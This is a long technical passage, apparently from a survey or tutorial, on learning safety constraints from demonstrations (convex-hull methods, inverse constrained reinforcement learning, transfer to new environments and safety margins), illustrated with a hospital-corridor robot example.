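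$$J_{c_j}(\pi)=u_j^\top\sum_i\alpha_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\alpha_i J_{c_j}(\pi_i)\ \le\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

So $\pi$ is safe, which is Theorem 1 of Lindner and colleagues' paper. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the demonstrated points. The proof doesn't require the demonstrators to be any good at their tasks.

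A robot can produce such a policy by choosing one demonstrator at random and copying that person throughout. If it instead averages the demonstrators' action probabilities, it does not average their feature expectations, and it can enter a ward that none of them enters.

In the corridor example, suppose one porter always goes the long way and another takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips. With one feature for each route, their feature expectations are $(0,1)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$. The hull is the line segment between these points, which contains exactly the policies with $p$ between 0 and 0.3. If an inferred reward $\hat R$ is wrong, a robot that maximises it within the hull may lose some return, but it cannot break the limit. Without the hull constraint, an error of just over 0.25 per route was enough to send the robot through the ward on every trip.

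### Planning inside the hull

The hull of finitely many points is the set of solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality has the form $\hat u^\top f(\pi)\le\hat\xi$, which limits an expected cost. Theorem 2 uses these limits as the constraints of a CMDP, which standard algorithms can solve. The inferred costs may differ from the true ones, and there may be more or fewer of them. In the corridor, the inferred constraints are $p\le0.3$, which happens to be the true limit, and $p\ge0$, which holds for every policy.

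Lindner and colleagues find the inequalities with Quickhull, a standard algorithm for convex hulls. They build the hull in a lower-dimensional subspace if all the demonstrations lie in one. They add demonstrations one at a time, always choosing the one furthest from the current hull, and stop when the remaining ones are all close to it. This leaves out a little of the full hull without affecting safety, and gives the planner fewer constraints.

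If the new reward is linear in the same features and the environment has not changed, no policy inside the convex hull can beat the best single demonstration, because a linear function on a convex hull reaches its maximum at one of the points that generate the hull. In the corridor, the robot does as well by copying one of the two porters, for any such reward. Planning can do better when the reward depends on something the hull's features leave out, such as the robot's destination, or when the environment changes. It also helps when the robot has only recorded feature totals and no policy to copy.

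### Why no larger set is guaranteed

Corollary 1 shows that the same data cannot guarantee the safety of any policy outside the hull. If $f(\pi)$ lies outside, some plane separates it from the hull, and that plane defines a cost and a limit that $\pi$ exceeds but no demonstration does. If every demonstrator's reward is zero, every demonstrator is also optimal under that limit. The data are therefore consistent with $\pi$ being unsafe, even if the robot assumes that the demonstrators are optimal.

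This makes the method very restrictive when there are few demonstrations. If the robot sees only the porter who takes the short way on 30 per cent of trips, the hull is a single point, and the robot has to take the short way exactly as often. It is not allowed to switch to the long way for every trip, because the porter's behaviour would also be safe if the long way had a cost of 1 and the limit were 0.7, and always taking the long way would then exceed the limit. A designer who knows that the long way is harmless can add it to the data as a demonstration, without anybody having to walk it.

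The hull allows mixtures that nobody demonstrated, so Liu and colleagues (2024) slightly overstate the restriction when they write in their survey that the method assumes any unseen behaviour is unsafe. Methods that infer forbidden states can also be overcautious. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used 20 trajectories from two simulated experts who preferred different terrain. Their algorithm correctly identified water as forbidden, but it also forbade some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited.

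### How many demonstrators it takes

More demonstrators can reduce the robot's regret against the best safe policy, though they are not needed for safety. Theorem 3 assumes that each demonstrator is optimal within the limits and that future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The true safe set is a polytope, and an optimal policy for a linear reward generally lies at one of its vertices (corners). So the robot has no regret if an earlier demonstrator's reward led to the same vertex as the robot's reward.

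Let the safe set have at most $v$ vertices, and let $q$ be the probability that a random reward leads to a particular one. The chance that a new reward leads there and that none of $k$ demonstrators went there is $q(1-q)^k$. If $q\le\delta/v$, this is at most $\delta/v$. If $q$ is larger, it is still at most $\delta/v$ as long as

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/v)}{\log(1-\delta/v)}.$$

Summing the probabilities over the vertices shows that the robot has any regret with probability at most $\delta$. The corridor has two vertices, $p=0$ and $p=0.3$, so for $\delta=0.05$ the theorem requires 146 demonstrators. If half of all rewards favour each route, five demonstrators are enough.

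The number of vertices can grow very quickly with the number of features. By a theorem of Peter McMullen, a polytope with $m$ faces in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $m^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ vertices. With 20 faces in 10 dimensions the maximum is 4,004, and the bound then requires about 900,000 demonstrators. With 40 faces in 20 dimensions, the maximum number of vertices is about 40 million. (Some faces come from the environment and not from a cost limit. In the corridor, the vertex at $p=0$ exists because probabilities cannot be negative.)

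Theorem 4 covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose a safe policy $\pi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta J_{R_i}(\pi))$, where $R_i$ is the demonstrator's own reward. Its bound replaces the denominator above with $\log(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)})$. The bound cannot be right as stated, because the required number of demonstrators falls to zero as $\beta$ goes to zero and their choices become completely random. The proof treats the probability density at a vertex as the probability of choosing exactly that vertex, which is zero when the safe policies form a continuum.

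The theorem's other conclusion, that expected regret goes to zero as the number of demonstrators grows, does not need that step, because some demonstrations will come close to each vertex. For example, if $k$ porters choose $p$ uniformly between 0 and 0.3, the highest choice averages $0.3k/(k+1)$. When the short corridor is worth 1, the robot's expected regret is $0.3/(k+1)$, or 0.01 with 29 porters.

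### Estimated features

So far the robot has known each demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. In practice it has to estimate them by averaging over $N$ recorded trajectories. If no estimate overstates any of a demonstrator's costs by more than $\varepsilon$, the first proof still works with $\xi_j+\varepsilon$ in place of $\xi_j$, so the violation is at most $\varepsilon$. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted cost of a trajectory lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all $nk$ combinations of cost and demonstrator gives

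$$N\ >\ \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

trajectories per demonstrator, for a violation of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Theorem 5 in Lindner and colleagues' paper instead has

$$N\ >\ \frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

The appendix proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which gives the same result as Hoeffding's here. The proof omits a square, so the printed theorem has the wrong power of $1-\gamma$, though its extra factor $d$ sometimes makes up for this. In the corridor, each trajectory is one trip ($\gamma=0$). With two features, two porters and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the printed formula requires 1,476 trips per porter and the corrected one requires 738.

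The printed bound is too small when $d<1/(1-\gamma)$, which is common in long tasks. Suppose each trajectory is a long series of trips with $\gamma=0.99$, so the limit becomes 30 and the equivalent tolerance becomes $\varepsilon=5$. The printed formula then gives only 15 trajectories per porter, while the corrected one still gives 738. Suppose also that the second porter picks one route for each whole series, choosing the short one with probability 0.3. After 15 series, there is a 28 per cent chance that the estimated cost is more than 5 too high. The robot could then break the limit by more than the tolerance, although the theorem bounds the chance of this at 5 per cent.

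The robot also needs a record of which trajectories came from the same person. If it treats each trip as a separate demonstration, one trip through the short corridor counts as a policy that always goes that way. The hull then extends to $p=1$, and the robot may exceed the limit by 0.7.

To avoid even small violations, the robot can use only points that lie in the hull no matter where the true feature expectations fall within their confidence regions. Lindner and colleagues note that this can be too conservative. If each porter's frequency is known to within 0.05, the robot has to keep $p$ between 0.05 and 0.25, so it can't always go the long way, even though the first porter did.

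### New tasks and new environments

The proof that mixtures are safe does not use the environment's dynamics. So if a new environment has the same limits and its costs are the same function of the features, any policy there with feature expectations inside the hull from the original environment is safe. The demonstrators' own policies may be unsafe in the new environment, because the same actions can produce different feature expectations.

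The last part of this argument depends on the choice of features. Suppose again that the robot moves to a hospital where the short corridor passes two wards. If the feature is the number of wards passed, the hull runs from 0 to 0.3 and each short trip now counts as 2, so the robot takes the short corridor on at most 15 per cent of trips. Its expected cost is 0.3, as it should be. If the feature records only the route, the hull still allows the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips, and the expected cost rises to 0.6.

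*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) addresses this problem for constraints learned directly on states. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, and it depends on the dynamics. For example, a car approaching a wall may still be able to stop on a dry road when it would be too close to stop on ice.

The hull should also be built without features that may change harmlessly between tasks. If drivers have only turned left or right at a junction, and one feature indicates going straight, the hull excludes going straight. Dropping that feature allows it, but this is safe only if we know that the costs don't depend on the direction of travel. A new environment may also have no policy inside the hull. For example, if the hospital closes the long way round, every trip goes through the ward and $p=1$.

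### The experiments

The first experiments by Lindner and colleagues (2024) used 10 by 10 gridworlds and 100 random seeds. The robot earned reward in goal cells, while several constraints limited how often it could visit certain other cells. The rewards, costs and limits were random. The robot kept the same distribution of goals, faced new goals, or moved to a grid where its moves had a different chance of randomly going astray.

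No earlier method learned constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards in this setting, so the comparison used three baselines built from inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a reward from each demonstration and added their average to the new task's reward. The second split each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third also inferred a shared penalty but was given the demonstrators' true task rewards. The comparison also included imitation learning. With enough data, copying the pooled demonstrations reproduces a mixture of them, which is safe in the original environment but ignores the new task.

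CoCoRL's policies were safe in every setting, and their return approached that of the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. The IRL baselines often broke the limits. In Lindner and colleagues' first version of the experiments, on 3-by-3 grids, the baseline with the true rewards earned high returns by breaking the limits. Its shared penalty did not keep it safe even though it knew the rewards, as their Proposition 2 would suggest. The other two baselines were unsafe with few demonstrations and became safe with more, but then earned much less than CoCoRL.

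The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way intersection. The features included the car's position, speed and heading, and indicators for crashing, leaving the road and speeding. In one test, the constraints were learned from left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight safely. In another, the surrounding drivers were very defensive during learning and very aggressive afterwards. Over five random seeds, CoCoRL stayed safe and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations. IRL usually avoided crashes, which also reduce the reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances, which conflict with the reward.

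With few demonstrations the hull was small, and the planner, which relied on random search, sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then switched to a fallback controller that stopped before the intersection and earned a return of 0. Every policy the planner did find in the hull was safe. The researchers knew that the fallback was also safe because standing still broke none of the simulated constraints, but Theorem 1 does not cover controllers outside the hull. On a real road, stopping may be dangerous.

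These results are good evidence that estimation and planning errors did not undermine the guarantee in practice. The experiments did not test its main assumptions, because the demonstrations came from a planner that obeyed the constraints, and the features were chosen so that the costs were linear in them.

### Unsafe demonstrators and missing features

A single unsafe demonstrator can undo the guarantee. If a third porter takes the short corridor on half of all trips, the hull extends to $p=0.5$ and the robot may break the limit by 0.2, however many careful porters it has seen. A mixture can never exceed a limit by more than the worst demonstration does, but the method needs many demonstrators, so at least one is likely to be unsafe. If one person in a hundred is unsafe, a group of 200 includes at least one unsafe person with probability 0.87.

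Lindner and colleagues suggest safety labels as one remedy. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use labels to learn a polytope in a language model's internal representation, which has thousands of dimensions. Quickhull is too slow there, because its running time for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions is on the order of $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. They instead use gradient descent to fit the polytope's faces as a classifier that separates safe text from unsafe text. When the representation of a new response leaves the polytope, their algorithm moves it back inside before the model produces the next word. This made several kinds of attack less successful and hardly affected the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

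However, Theorem 1 does not apply to a fitted boundary, which can have unsafe points on the safe side. On three language models, the polytope classified 84 to 91 per cent of test examples correctly. The shape may be simpler than the number of dimensions suggests, since *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that two planes were enough in its feature space.

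Labels do not help if the features leave out something that determines how harmful a trip is. Suppose a trip through the ward has a cost of 1 by day and 3 at night, and the porter takes this short route on 30 per cent of trips, always by day. If the features record the route but not the hour, a robot that makes all of its short trips at night can stay inside the hull with an expected cost of 0.9, three times the limit. Adding a feature for night trips through the ward solves this, because no porter has made one and the hull then excludes them. But it excludes them even if the patients would sleep through them, and every further feature restricts the robot in the same way.

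To allow behaviour outside the hull, a robot needs other evidence of where the limits lie. One source is the better options that demonstrators didn't take. If a porter's reward is known and a better route was available, his avoiding it suggests that a constraint ruled it out. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a learned model of the dynamics to generate such alternatives and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to carry them out.

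## Inferring the constraint separately from the reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) turns this kind of evidence into a general method. The robot knows the demonstrator's reward and looks for a cost function that explains why the demonstrator did not earn more. Suppose the hospital forbids all trips through the ward, so the limit is zero, and a porter always takes the long way round. The short corridor would have earned him a reward of 1 instead of 0, so the robot infers that something rules it out. He never goes through the kitchen either, but that route would earn −0.5, so he would avoid it even if the hospital allowed it.

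Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into conditions on the cost function. To test an action, they suppose that the robot takes it once and then follows the demonstrator's policy:

| Action in a given state | Its long-run cost, compared with the demonstrator's |
| --- | --- |
| The demonstrator takes it | Equal |
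| The demonstrator never takes it, although it would earn more | Higher |
| The demonstrator never takes it, and it would earn no more | No higher |

With a limit of zero, these conditions assign a positive cost to the short corridor and zero cost to the kitchen. They apply only if the limit is zero (a hard constraint) or the demonstrator does not randomise, so they do not cover the porter from the earlier sections, who takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips. His average cost is 0.3 and a short trip costs 1, so the first condition would reject the true cost function.

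### The most likely constraint

ICRL grew out of a method for hard constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a slightly noisy demonstrator who picks an allowed trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, and $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{\beta R}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ allows. Forbidding more makes $Z(C)$ smaller, so every remaining trajectory becomes more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes as much of the expected behaviour as possible without removing any demonstration.

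In the hospital with $\beta=5$, forbidding the short corridor makes each of the porter's trips 138 times as likely. Forbidding the kitchen as well raises the likelihood of each trip by only another 8 per cent, but over 30 trips this compounds to a factor of 11. A robot that only maximises the likelihood will therefore always forbid everything it has not seen demonstrated.

To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry forbid one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the average improvement per demonstration falls below a threshold, which was 0.1 on a logarithmic scale in their tests. Forbidding the short corridor improves the fit by 4.9 and forbidding the kitchen improves it by 0.08, so the algorithm would stop after the corridor. They also prove that this greedy search removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best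 set of the same size.

With 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm found the constraints that affected behaviour. It missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, which demonstrators would rarely make even if it were allowed. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked and marked three free cells as forbidden. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single trip through the ward is enough for it to treat the short corridor as allowed.

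### Cost, multiplier and policy

Later methods learn a cost function, often a neural network, and allow limits above zero. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the problem as a game with three levels:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. At the innermost level, the robot finds the best policy for the reward minus the penalty. The middle level adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ until that policy meets the limit, and the outer level searches for the cost function that best separates the robot's policy from the demonstrator's. For each candidate cost, the limit is the demonstrator's expected cost, so the robot doesn't need to know the true limit. If the candidate is the true cost and the porter takes the short corridor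 on 30 per cent of trips, the robot may take it on at most 30 per cent of its trips. The tie that made inverse reinforcement learning unsafe is harmless here because the planner enforces the limit directly.

Kim and colleagues prove that the procedure finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and has a cost at most $\bar\varepsilon T$ higher, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\bar\varepsilon$ shrinks as training goes on. In each round, the robot's policy costs no more than the demonstrator's under that round's candidate cost function. The algorithm picks the candidates with an online learning method, which ensures that the excess cost under any fixed function it could have picked, averaged over rounds, is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ per step higher than under the candidates. If the true cost function is one of these, the average excess under it is at most $\bar\varepsilon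 T$, and at least one round must do as well as the average. For 100 steps and $\bar\varepsilon=0.001$, the excess is at most 0.1.

The theorem doesn't identify that round. Kim and colleagues choose one using validation data, but nobody can measure the true cost on those data. A robot could avoid this choice by picking a round at random and following that round's policy throughout, because its expected cost would then be the average over rounds. The bound is relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator breaks the limit, the robot may too. The bound also covers only the task the robot trained on.

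### Merging the constraint into the reward

Instead of learning $c$ and $\lambda$ separately, the robot can learn a single reward correction $\Delta r$ that makes the demonstrator optimal under $r+\Delta r$. When the task changes, the robot replaces $r$ and keeps $\Delta r$. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches by how many samples each needs. Ignoring logarithmic terms, their bounds are

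$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the correction and }\ \frac{\gamma^2K^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the cost.}$$

The second is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. ICRL needs the extra samples to estimate the return of each untaken action, which determines whether the action must be forbidden. The constant $K$ adds to the difference. It is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero gap in return between an action and the demonstrator's policy, so a gap one-tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many samples.

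However, both formulas are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove that a method needs more data. The target accuracy $\varepsilon$ also refers to error in reward for one method and error in cost for the other. Both analyses assume the learner can pick any state and action, see what happens next, and ask what the expert would do in that state, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

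### What happens when the task changes

A reward correction can stop working in a new environment. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with two paths. The first earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, so the expert takes the second, which earns 1. For any $b>0$, a correction of $-1-b$ on the unsafe state explains the choice. Suppose that in a new environment the unsafe path earns $2+b$ and the safe one $1-b$. After the correction, the unsafe path is worth 1, which is more than $1-b$, so the robot takes it. Increasing $b$ only increases the change in rewards needed to cancel the correction.

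Their Theorem 5.3 states the general condition. Let $Q(a)$ be the corrected long-run value of an action $a$ in the old environment, and $D(a)$ the change in that value in the new one. If $e$ is the expert's action and $u$ an unsafe one, the robot prefers $u$ when

$$D(u)-D(e)\ >\ Q(e)-Q(u).$$

If $u$ also beats every other action in the same way, the robot takes $u$. The theorem mostly rearranges terms, but it separates $D$ into the effects of new rewards, new dynamics and a new optimal policy, any one of which can be enough.

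In one of their grids, the goal is worth 10, and a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell makes the safe move worth 2.4 and the unsafe move 1.9. With the same penalty, doubling the goal's value and making some moves random raises the unsafe move to 6.8 and the safe move to 4.0. Keeping the safe move better would take a penalty above 5.7, but the expert's behaviour in the old grid is consistent with any penalty above 2.5.

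An inferred cost does better when the constraint is hard, meaning that the limit on cost is zero. Lemma 5.2 concerns actions that would earn more than the expert's in both environments. As long as its estimation error is small, the robot has inferred a positive cost for each of these actions. No reward can make up for a positive cost under a hard constraint, so the robot avoids them all in the new environment too.

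The lemma does not cover harmful actions that the demonstrator had no reason to take in the original environment. Suppose the hospital also forbids the kitchen, and the robot's new task is to deliver meals, which makes the kitchen route worth 2. The porter had no reason to go there, so the robot inferred no cost for the kitchen and now goes through it. Lindner and colleagues' mixtures of demonstrated policies err toward caution instead, excluding the kitchen because no porter has used it.

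With a positive limit, new dynamics can cancel an inferred cost as well. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples (leaving out a discount factor common to all the figures), the limit is 0.8 and a forbidden path has a true cost of 1. An inferred cost of 0.85 explains why the expert avoids it. In the new environment, a move along this path succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The robot calculates an expected cost of 0.765 and takes the path, but the true expected cost is 0.9. The appendix restores the guarantee for positive limits only if the dynamics stay the same and the expert's old policy is still optimal. (The next section shows how a safety margin can absorb errors in a learned cost.)

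The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. In the new versions, the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much and moves went astray twice as often. The reward correction learned faster in the original grids but led to unsafe policies in the new ones, whereas policies based on the inferred costs became safe and earned about as much as the expert. In a test with a limit of 0.015 and unchanged dynamics, the correction kept the robot safe up to a 40 per cent increase in the goal's value and failed at 60 per cent. The inferred cost kept it safe up to the highest value tested, twice the original. On a simulated running robot, the correction failed when rewards were 10 per cent higher and there was some sensor noise. Most of these results come from three random seeds, and the changes in reward were the kind that should, in theory, defeat a fixed penalty.

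### A correction can still serve as a constraint

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had defended the simpler method a year earlier. Their main theorem concerns classes of cost functions in which every positive multiple of a member is also a member. For such a class, searching over both $c$ and $\lambda$ is redundant, because $\lambda c$ is already in the class. The three-level game then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward subtracted. (Such a class is unbounded, so Kim and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it.)

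In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues tested this method on five simulated robots. By most measures, the basic version broke constraints less often than a standard ICRL algorithm. A version with several improvements to training also earned more reward before the first violation. When 20 to 80 per cent of the demonstrations were unsafe, both methods kept violations near zero. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler method is always better, because results varied a lot between runs and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

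These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who tested the correction as a fixed penalty. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a robot can instead learn the correction as part of the reward and then impose it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. In the corridor, suppose the porter makes a short trip 30 per cent of the time, and the robot learns from this a correction of −1 for a short trip. If a short trip is worth 2 in the next task, a robot that keeps the penalty at 1 always goes short. A robot that imposes the correction as a constraint limits the expected penalty to the porter's 0.3, and the multiplier rises to 2. The scale of the correction doesn't matter under the constraint, because doubling the correction also doubles the limit.

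The learned constraint function has to behave like a cost, so Hugessen and colleagues encourage it to be positive and add a term to the training objective that pushes it towards zero wherever the expert goes. This suits their benchmarks, which mostly forbid part of the track outright. But the porter uses the short corridor, so the term would push the corridor's cost towards zero and understate how much a trip disturbs patients.

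### How close to optimal a transferred cost is

A robot could satisfy any hard constraint by forbidding everything the expert did not do, so Yue and colleagues also ask how much an inferred cost distorts decisions in a new environment. They call the cost $\varepsilon$-transferable if the optimal policy under the true cost is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred cost. A small $\varepsilon$ means the inferred cost doesn't penalise good behaviour much, but it does not bound violations.

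Their Theorem 5.7 assumes that the true cost is the same in both environments, that the objective includes an entropy bonus, and that every policy visits every allowed state at least some minimum fraction of the time. The proof then gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2k_1}\left(\lambda' d\sin\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{k_2}}\right)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the true and inferred costs, and $\lambda'$ is the multiplier in the new task. The angle $\theta$ measures how much the dynamics have changed and is zero if they are the same. The error that the new reward causes under the old dynamics is $\varepsilon_1$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants of the problem. (The printed theorem omits $\lambda'$, and for some sizes of the two terms its bound is smaller than the proof supports.)

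So an error in the cost matters more when the dynamics have changed more. However, the theorem does not give useful numerical bounds. With $\gamma=0.9$, penalised rewards of size up to 1 and an entropy weight of 0.1, the constant $k_2$ contains a factor of $e^{-200}$, so the bound is far larger than any possible loss unless $\varepsilon_1$ is practically zero.

### What behaviour can identify

ICRL depends heavily on knowing the reward. Suppose the porter who takes the short corridor 30 per cent of the time has an entropy bonus of weight 1. His behaviour then implies that $r-\lambda c=-0.85$ for a short trip. If the robot knows that $r=1$, it can infer that $\lambda c=1.85$. If it knows neither $r$ nor $\lambda c$, it can't separate them. If it knows that $c=1$ but doesn't know $r$, it can infer only that $r$ is at least −0.85, because a higher multiplier can offset any higher reward.

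Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this last case, where the costs are known. They prove that an inferred reward leads to the right policies for all cost limits and all small changes in the dynamics only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee this match. They can if the rewards are linear in features and zero is the only reward the features can express that is a combination of costs and potential shaping. If the dynamics are known, computing the rank of a matrix is enough to check this condition.

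They tested the condition on a grid with 36 cells and two constrained areas. When only the 20 boundary cells could carry a reward, the condition held, and the inferred reward led to almost no loss after they lifted the constraints. When all 36 cells could carry a reward, the condition failed, and the loss was 0.0017. Ignoring the constraints during inference led to much larger losses, 0.29 and 0.59 for the two sets of features, where the highest reward per step was 0.5.

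Shaping also makes costs ambiguous. Adding $\eta(s)-\gamma\eta(s')$ to the cost of each step changes every policy's total cost by the same amount in the original environment. When costs depend only on the state and action, the learner must average the second term over the original dynamics, so the change is no longer the same for every policy under new dynamics. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues (2024) remove this ambiguity by fixing the cost at zero wherever the demonstrator goes.

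### Several tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of other tasks can show which untested behaviour is allowed. If a second porter delivers meals and regularly goes through the kitchen, the robot can rule out a constraint there. Kim and colleagues extend their game to this setting, with a known reward for each task, one shared cost function and a separate multiplier per task. Lindner and colleagues proved that a single penalty cannot always explain two demonstrators with different rewards, but their result does not apply here because the separate multipliers let each task scale the cost differently.

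Kim and colleagues also give a condition for identifying the true cost up to scale. They require one optimal demonstrator for each state-action pair, each with a cost exactly at the limit and none a mixture of the others. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions would need 400 demonstrators. A candidate cost passes their test if the expected cost computed from each demonstrator's occupancy measure is the same. But every policy's occupancy measure has the same total, so a constant cost also passes, and adding a constant to the true cost gives another solution. With discounting, adding potential shaping does too. Any number of demonstrations can therefore identify the cost only up to these changes.

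### Confidence levels and comparisons

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues make their constraints stricter when data are scarce. They describe their uncertainty about a trajectory's safety with a Beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown proportion. Suppose $n$ people have called similar trajectories safe, nobody has called one unsafe, and the robot initially considered all proportions equally likely. At 90 per cent confidence, the robot would assume that at least $0.1^{1/(n+1)}$ of people consider the trajectory safe, which is 32 per cent after one judgement, 81 per cent after 10 and 98 per cent after 100.

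Their algorithm uses a neural network instead of polling people. The network compares the trajectory with each expert demonstration and outputs numbers that stand in for these counts. It learns to produce numbers that make the demonstrations likely under the resulting constraint. This training does not ensure that the numbers match people's real judgements, so the 90 per cent figure is only as reliable as the network. A designer could test its reliability by asking people about a sample of trajectories the algorithm accepted.

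Comparisons between trajectories give a different kind of evidence, because they can include unsafe behaviour. If people consistently prefer a long trip worth 0 to a short one worth 1, they must value avoiding the disturbance to patients at more than 1. The ranked demonstrations that Papadimitriou and Brown use can also show that some violations are worse than others. For example, people might rank trips through the ward at night below trips by day, and both below trips that avoid it. A porter who never enters the ward can't reveal that difference. But somebody has to produce or simulate the bad trips, and comparing single trips does not determine how often the robot may take the short corridor, so a limit on expected cost has to come from elsewhere.

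### States from which failure is unavoidable

When people demonstrate safe driving, they avoid some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. On a dry road, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so a careful driver at that speed is never closer than 6.25 metres to a wall. If driving fast and braking late would save time, ICRL marks the states closer than that as forbidden, along with the crash itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that the learned set is, in general, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

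Scobee and Sastry's algorithm builds part of this set explicitly. It forbids any action that is certain to lead to a state with no allowed actions, and repeats this step until there are no more such actions to forbid.

In the original environment, such a set is convenient because the robot can stay safe by checking only whether its next state is in it. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. A robot that checks one step ahead against the set it learned on a dry road would accept a distance of 15 metres and then be unable to stop. A robot that plans its whole path under the new dynamics would predict that it will enter the forbidden set, and slow down earlier. A robot that learned on ice and drives on a dry road keeps four times the necessary distance. It is safe but slow, and more planning does not help, because the learned set doesn't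 show where the wall is.

Planning ahead works only if the learned set includes the failures themselves. In Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers, the algorithm left some obstacle cells unmarked because the cells it had marked were enough to make visits to them unlikely. The learned constraints don't keep out a robot that can reach one of the unmarked cells another way, for instance by skidding.

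The 2026 method of Zhang, Chou and Chiu depends on the dynamics at an even earlier stage, because it uses a learned dynamics model to generate better alternatives that the demonstrator didn't take. If the model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open, the route behind it looks like a better option that the porter avoided, and the robot marks it as forbidden. It is more dangerous for the model to wrongly predict that a forbidden shortcut is blocked, because the method then never generates the shortcut as an alternative, and the robot has no basis for inferring a constraint there.

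## Setting a safety margin for estimation error

An inferred cost function is an estimate, and a robot that relies on it can exceed the true limit if the estimate is too low for the actions it takes. The simplest protection is to add a safety margin by having the robot plan with a stricter limit than the real one. A margin can cover any error of known size, but it reduces the reward somewhat, and it is possible only if some policy keeps the true cost strictly below the real limit.

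### How large the margin has to be

Suppose that the estimate $\hat c$ differs from the true cost $c$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so for every policy

$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ J_{\hat c}(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $\kappa=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the robot keeps its estimated cost below $\xi-\kappa$, its true cost is at most $\xi$. This holds for any reward and any planner that respects the stricter limit, even if the planner isn't optimal.

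In the corridor example each trip is a single step, so $\kappa=\varepsilon$. Let the robot estimate the cost of the short corridor at 0.8 instead of 1, and the cost of the long way correctly at 0:

| Error the robot allows for | Planning constraint | Probability of short corridor | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.8p\le0.3$ | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 on either route | $0.8p\le0.1$ | 0.125 | 0 |
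| 0.2 on the short corridor only | $(0.8+0.2)p\le0.3$ | 0.3 | 0 |

A uniform margin of 0.2 makes the robot safe but loses more than half of the return it could have earned, because it also allows for the long way having a cost of 0.2. If the robot knows that the long way has zero cost, it can add 0.2 to the estimated cost of the short corridor alone, and it then finds the best safe policy. More generally, the robot can plan with $\hat c(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)$, where the allowance $\varepsilon(s,a)$ depends on how well it knows the cost of action $a$ in state $s$.

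The margin should be based on the largest error rather than the average, because the average depends on whose behaviour it covers. For a porter who uses the short corridor on 10 per cent of trips, the estimate is only 0.02 too low on average. A robot with a margin of 0.02 would use the corridor on 35 per cent of trips and exceed the limit by 0.05, because planning shifts its behaviour towards the action whose estimate is too low.

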